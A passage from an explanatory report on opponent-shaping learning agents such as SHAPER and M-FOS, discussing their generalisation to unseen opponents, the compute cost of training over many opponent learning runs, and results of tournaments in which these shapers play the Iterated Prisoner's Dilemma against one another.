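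Robotics researchers have a similar problem when they train a robot in simulation. They often vary the simulator's physics at random so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions, or fit the simulator to measurements of the real machine. A shaper's developer could likewise train against opponents with different learning rates, networks and algorithms. Testing every candidate against ten kinds of opponent would raise the cost of SHAPER's run from $3,300 to a still modest $33,000 or so, but whether the trained shaper would work on a real opponent is much less certain. In Lee and colleagues' IPD tournament, SHAPER and M-FOS lost their advantage over LOLA against opponents they hadn't trained on.

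The experiments with M-FOS, SHAPER, COALA-PG, DUOS and ShapeLLM all ran in simulations the researchers controlled, and none involved a deployed learner. Khan and colleagues give self-driving cars that learn on the road as an example of where shaping might eventually matter, but wrote in 2024 that its "practical implications are limited".

### Cheaper compute for both sides

Falling prices might eventually make long-horizon shaping practical, since a run that costs $3,300 today could cost $3.30 in about 17 years. But opponents will have cheaper compute too, and will probably use it for larger models and longer learning.

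A shaper that trains over N trials pays for about N complete learning runs by its opponent, plus its own play and updates. N was a million for SHAPER in IPD in the Matrix and 1,000 for M-FOS in the Coin Game. Each of the opponent's learning runs cost about a third of a cent in SHAPER's case. If each run cost $1,000, a million trials would cost $1 billion and 1,000 trials would cost $1 million. Cheaper chips reduce both sides' costs equally and leave N unchanged. If prices fell tenfold and the opponent's owner used the saving to train for ten times as long, the shaper's bill would stay the same.

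The reply is weaker when something other than compute limits the opponent. Software that learns from one day of sales at a time gets 365 updates a year however cheap chips become, while the cost of simulating that year keeps falling. Some owners will also have no reason to use a larger model. Better algorithms can also reduce N, as the first stage of DUOS's training did in the IPD.

Opponents could also use their extra compute to become shapers. Khan and colleagues paired their trained shapers in IPD in the Matrix, with their parameters fixed. SHAPER had earned 22.44 per episode against naive learners, but earned 16.48 against a copy of itself and 7.32 against M-FOS, which earned 5.08. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each, so SHAPER lost most of its benefit against M-FOS. Against the Good Shepherd, however, SHAPER earned 28.61 and its opponent 20.23, more than either earned against a copy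 of itself. All three had trained only against naive learners, so the results don't show what would happen if both sides used cheaper compute to prepare for each other.
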